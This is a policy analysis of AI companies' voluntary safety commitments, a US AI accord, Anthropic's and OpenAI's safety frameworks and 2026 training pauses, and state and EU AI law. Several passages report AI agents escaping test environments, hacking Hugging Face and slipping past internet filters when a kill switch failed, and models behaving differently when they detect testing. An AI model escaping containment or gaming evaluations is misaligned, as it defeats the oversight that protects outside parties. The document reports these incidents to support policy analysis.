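The third layer is the main advance on the 2023 promises, which included outside testing of new models but no outside check on a company's own controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and the companies together will decide what counts as good practice.

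On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for parts of this, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

- *By 31 December 2026*, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- *By 31 January 2027*, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

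Anyone will be able to check whether a company announced its plans on time and, if it names an auditor, whether it hired one. The January deadline is looser because companies promised only to aim for their committees to meet by then. Reuters also does not report what the minimum standards must contain.

The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to its rivals or the public. The arrangement therefore does not match Trump's description of companies "policing each other". The companies could use their regular meetings to compare audit results, as nuclear executives do with INPO's ratings, but they have not promised to.

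### Can anyone enforce the Accord?

The Cato Institute welcomes the Accord as a flexible form of self-regulation. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive, whereas expert auditors can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt, without needing a government license. It also argues that a voluntary promise could acquire legal force in two ways. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a company that broke a public commitment. Courts might also come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, in which case a company that ignored them could be negligent even if it had never signed the Accord.

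FTC enforcement would work better for some parts of the Accord than for others. It would be easy to show that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would be much harder to show that a company had lied when it called its controls "robust", and the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide that. A company can also avoid the risk of an FTC case by promising less or not signing, so enforcement would fall on the firms that volunteered and miss any free riders. If a new developer never signed, a court might take years to hold it to the industry's standard.

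The Accord doesn't say what sanctions the government may use, and the Cato Institute worries that officials could therefore punish a company they disliked with little justification, for instance through export controls. Critics who want stricter rules fear that officials will do nothing, which the same omission would also allow. The people involved may matter as much as the law. The FTC's chairman is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His agency would therefore have to decide whether to sue companies whose deadlines the task force had negotiated.

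Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, told the journalist David Sanger (2026), "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough." He said the government now needs to act again. Buchanan has a stake in defending the Biden administration's record, but he has also consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so he is hardly hostile to the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

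Sanger adds that many of the companies were already taking the steps in the Accord when they signed it. The previous summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies, and the developers mostly found out afterwards. If the same kinds of controls were in place then, writing them into an accord will not make them work better. He thinks the Accord goes further than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because companies will embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. But the wording of the third layer promises only independent assessments and doesn't specify how often the auditor will visit or whom it may tell.

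David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the Accord as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He is probably right that a treaty would take years, and a voluntary promise can bring results in the meantime, as the braking pledge did. But Congress could instead pass a domestic law that also covered companies outside the Accord.

### Which promises were kept

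Companies have most reliably kept promises that also helped their business or required little of them. All 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge reported what their models could do, which also served as advertising. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a government consortium. Among the eight that made audio or image models, compliance on watermarking averaged 84%. The average for all 16 was 92%, but only because companies with nothing to watermark received full marks.

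AI companies did fairly well on promises to produce a specific document by a set date. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework, including all six companies that later signed the Accord. The eight that have not are mostly smaller or less advanced developers, though a firm that is behind today can catch up.

Companies did much worse on promises to allow outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and only they could show that their safety tests covered every danger named in the 2023 pledge. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Some promises, such as "advancing privacy", were too vague for anyone to tell whether companies kept them.

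Pausing if a model became too dangerous would have been the most expensive promise to keep. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to do this on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so revising a framework does not always break a promise. But the purpose of the thresholds was to commit companies not to build a model whose risks they could not control.

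Based on this record, the Accord's signatories will probably hire their auditors by 31 December, because the task is specific, has a deadline, and costs little compared with their other spending. The Accord will face a harder test if an auditor reports that a valuable new model is not under control.

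## Whether AI companies' own limits hold under competition

The most important limits that AI companies also set for themselves are their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before governments asked companies for them at the Seoul summit, and other companies soon copied the idea. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew the strictest promise in its framework because rivals might not match it, but both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed valuable work that year to improve safety.

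### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to apply the third of its safety levels to any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education build a biological weapon. That level included defences against misuse and against thieves not working for a government.

Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists five more, which Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published around the Seoul deadline of February 2025. Most of these five companies had promised a government they would publish one, so the first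 three companies are better evidence that a safety norm can emerge without a law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), attributes this kind of copying to a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the market account, except that companies are competing for scarce researchers instead of customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it, but it would explain why the companies that compete hardest for researchers acted first.

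The policy also changed what Anthropic did. To meet the policy's third level, the company built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it began using them in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. In the same month it narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one and that the main danger came from users. That may be right, but the change shows how easily a company can relax a standard just before having to meet it.

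### The promise Anthropic withdrew

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic might have "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The table compares the last version of the policy before the change with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

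| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out Anthropic's own safety plans, and to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If rivals are careless | The promise still applies, unless Anthropic revises the policy | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
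| Models that greatly speed up AI research | At least enough security to stop governments from stealing them | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of AI development and a published risk report |
| Outside experts | Anthropic asks for their views | They review the risk reports on highly capable models and publish their comments |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials ended. Second, Anthropic said that the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research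 organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

All three stem from what Anthropic itself calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Staffordshire potters reasoned the same way in 1863.

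But Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had met its third safety level with reasonable effort, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels that it expected to be much harder. The carmakers behaved similarly when they kept their undemanding pledge on automatic brakes and then fought a stricter rule.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's policy has included an appendix on competitors that sets out what the company still promises.

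- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* It will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes that its lead is significant.
- *Every close competitor has strong safeguards.* It will delay until its own are at least as good.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost.* It will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

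None of these covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

Conditional promises can still work, as in the repeated two-firm game, but only if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

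OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk. If several companies had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for announcing the change in advance but says that people had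 relied on the old promises and that trust between laboratories and governments will now be harder to build.

Karnofsky is right about the wording, but Zvi's point matters more for self-regulation. A promise is most valuable to rivals when it is hard to keep. If they expect the company to drop it then, they have little reason to hold back in return.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as a doubling in the pace of progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy would have barred Anthropic from training a model that dramatically accelerated progress unless it could protect the model against theft by governments,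 but this requirement no longer applied under version 3.4. Three weeks later the company nevertheless announced that it was delaying its next model, partly to protect it better from theft.

### Three delays in 2026

| Company | When | What it delayed | What prompted the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A break-in by its own AI agents, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
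| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's escape from a restricted environment |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | The first stage of training its next model | No particular incident, according to the company |

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that early tests suggested the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The new security work caused significant costs and delays,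 and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

These measures did not prevent the next escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This time, OpenAI paused training for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. The company uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape containment.

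OpenAI gave up time and money in a close race, which is evidence that voluntary restraint is possible under competition. The warning about Astra came from a threshold that the company had written itself, so its framework affected a major decision. But both pauses followed failures that threatened OpenAI's own systems and reputation, which any firm has reason to protect. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if the danger fell mainly on outsiders and the delay lasted a year.

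Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety are not good enough by then. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects have continued.

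Google did not slow down in the same period, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would halve it, so Amodei has some reason to call the delay "very substantial". But six weeks is short compared with the year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk.

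### Calls for a slowdown

Amodei made that argument on 12 September 2026, when he said the whole industry should slow down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) describes his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with desks, badges and laptops. The American government might waive antitrust law so that competitors could agree on safety standards. Democracies would also seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones held back.

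Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. A safety practice had spread from one company to its main rival within hours. However, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to be watched. Every step that would slow it down depended on other companies or governments.

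By the end of November Anthropic had gone further, with its training delay and a new waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes the next one more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. So the company is prepared to wait, on its own, between a sixth and a quarter as long as its chief executive thinks everyone should, which gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces voluntary restraint.

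Many employees also want outside help. In July, more than 1,200 people working at AI companies asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

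A slowdown that covered only releases would miss part of the danger. In both the Hugging Face break-in and the escape of 20 September, the models caused trouble before OpenAI released them.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when it releases them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

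The duty to publish a framework mostly made existing practice compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and the European Union's AI Act. This fits the view that law often codifies what firms, or at least the leading ones, already do. The duty has more effect on laggards, since a company large enough to be covered can no longer promise a framework and then fail to produce one.

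The requirement to report incidents and the penalty for ignoring a published framework add more, because companies previously chose what to reveal and faced no fine for breaking their own rules. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause almost two months after the law took effect. In the terms used for older industries, SB 53 combines mandatory disclosure with a duty to keep current promises, but each company decides what to promise.

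The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

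Leading companies had already said they would do most of these things. The power to remove a model is new, and resembles the American nuclear regulator's power to close Peach Bottom. Its value will depend on whether the Commission can judge safety well enough to use it. The Commission also cannot easily stop a company from training a model elsewhere and using it internally.

A 2025 US federal bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and asked for a national disclosure standard instead (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He warned that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety measures as their models grew more powerful. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though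 the order cannot repeal those laws by itself. Amodei now wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go beyond it in many areas.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Companies can also face lawsuits for harm that no AI law mentions. If the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face sued the developer for negligence, a court would have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, and voluntary standards could influence its decision.

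Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts often look at an industry's customs when deciding whether someone was careless. Courts can also require more care than is customary. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs did without one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the cargo, so the judge found the whole industry's practice inadequate, by the same reasoning as Shavell's calculation of efficient care.

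If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer cannot protect itself just by matching its rivals' safety practices. Once several companies have shown that a safeguard is affordable, a court might expect it of the others. But the risk of lawsuits might also lead a cautious company to prefer a vague safety framework, since victims' lawyers could quote a precise one against it. Kierans and colleagues think careful documentation would help responsible developers defend themselves.

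Liability remains a weak deterrent to the worst outcomes, because a developer can lose no more than it owns. Insurance could help if premiums depended on safety, as it did for some boilers and nuclear plants. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause. Since late 2025, some American insurers have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies instead of pricing the risk.

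### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, think private rules are still the best option available. They favour standards that companies, academics and public-interest groups write together, as they have for the internet and mobile networks, over each company's own policy. They argue that standards bodies know the technology better than legislators, can revise their rules faster and can work across borders. They accept that private standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process, but argue that real private standards should be compared with real laws rather than ideal ones.

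The car industry's braking pledge supports the case for voluntary norms, since it put equipment in nearly every new car while regulators were still preparing a rule. But many digital standards, unlike safety rules, are necessary for a product to work. A phone that ignores the standard for mobile networks cannot make calls, so its maker has a strong reason to comply. American railways eventually wanted compatible couplers for much the same reason. An AI model works just as well for its customers if the developer skips a safety test, and it may reach them sooner.

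Aram Gavoor, a law professor whose work City Journal recommends, argues that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline" and that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies with less power to interpret and enforce the law. He thinks self-regulation can make economic sense for companies, and that Congress could later write it into law and use it to override conflicting state rules. City Journal acknowledges that the AI industry is used to competing, not collaborating, and envisions a private regulator with enforcement powers granted by Congress. So even this proposal relies on the state to deal with companies that refuse to cooperate.

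The opposing case is that competition weakens voluntary limits. Wildeford thinks that AI companies face the same temptation as the firms in the two-firm game. His example is Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition among its reasons. He says that voluntary practices can become law, as they did in aviation, but that aviation had decades to learn from its accidents. The record in AI supports him on the promises that require companies to give up the most. But companies have also added safeguards, paused training and given outsiders access, so the record does not show a simple race to the bottom.

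*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change how they behave. A company may therefore follow its framework honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. A government inspector who relies on the same tests may make the same mistake, so changing who writes the rules would not solve this problem.

### Do the leaders want to burden their rivals?

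Opponents of regulation suspect that the leading AI companies call for it to keep competitors out. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that these companies already have the safety teams and outside evaluators that a law would require, while smaller developers and those that publish their model weights would have to start paying for them. It adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has described the safety campaign as a moat. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar objection to Amodei's November proposals, saying that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules themselves.

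This charge has some support in economic theory, since a rule with a high fixed cost burdens a small firm much more than a large one. But Amodei's principles would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and SB 53 exempts companies with lower revenue from its main duties. Most start-ups use models that others have built, so these rules would hardly affect them. Well-funded challengers trying to join the leaders have the most to lose.

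A mandatory waiting period would apply to models that greatly improve on earlier ones, so it could hold back the leading company while a close competitor caught up. That makes it an odd choice for a firm that only wants to protect its lead. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so a developer that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. A company looking for protection would probably have asked for immunity in return for regulation. Other proposals could favour incumbents more, especially if those companies choose the auditors and write the standards that newcomers have to meet.

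AI Central notes that the leading companies were calling for binding federal oversight in September 2026, but at the end of the month they signed an accord that committed them to less than they had demanded in public. They may have accepted what the White House would offer. Their lobbying on the bills now before Congress will be better evidence of their position than their essays.

### The four questions

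1. *Was safety improving before the law?* Companies' precautions were. The frameworks, the filters for dangerous questions and much of the outside testing came before SB 53 and the European duties. But the models were becoming more dangerous at the same time, and no series of accidents or near misses goes back far enough to show whether the overall risk was rising or falling.

2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* Only partly. Competition for staff and public attention pulled the other leading developers along, but several companies that had promised a framework never published one. The problem is worse than in most older industries because Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that may let the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest.

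3. *What did the law add?* So far it has added penalties and compulsory reporting to practices that the leaders had mostly adopted. European regulators can also remove a model from the market, but they have had that power only since August 2026, so it is too early to measure any effect on safety.

4. *What other pressures were at work?* Accidents did most to change OpenAI's conduct in 2026. Employees and the threat of regulation also pushed companies towards caution, while rivals at home and in China pushed them to keep going. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway, but only for weeks or months, and each kept the right to decide when to speed up again.
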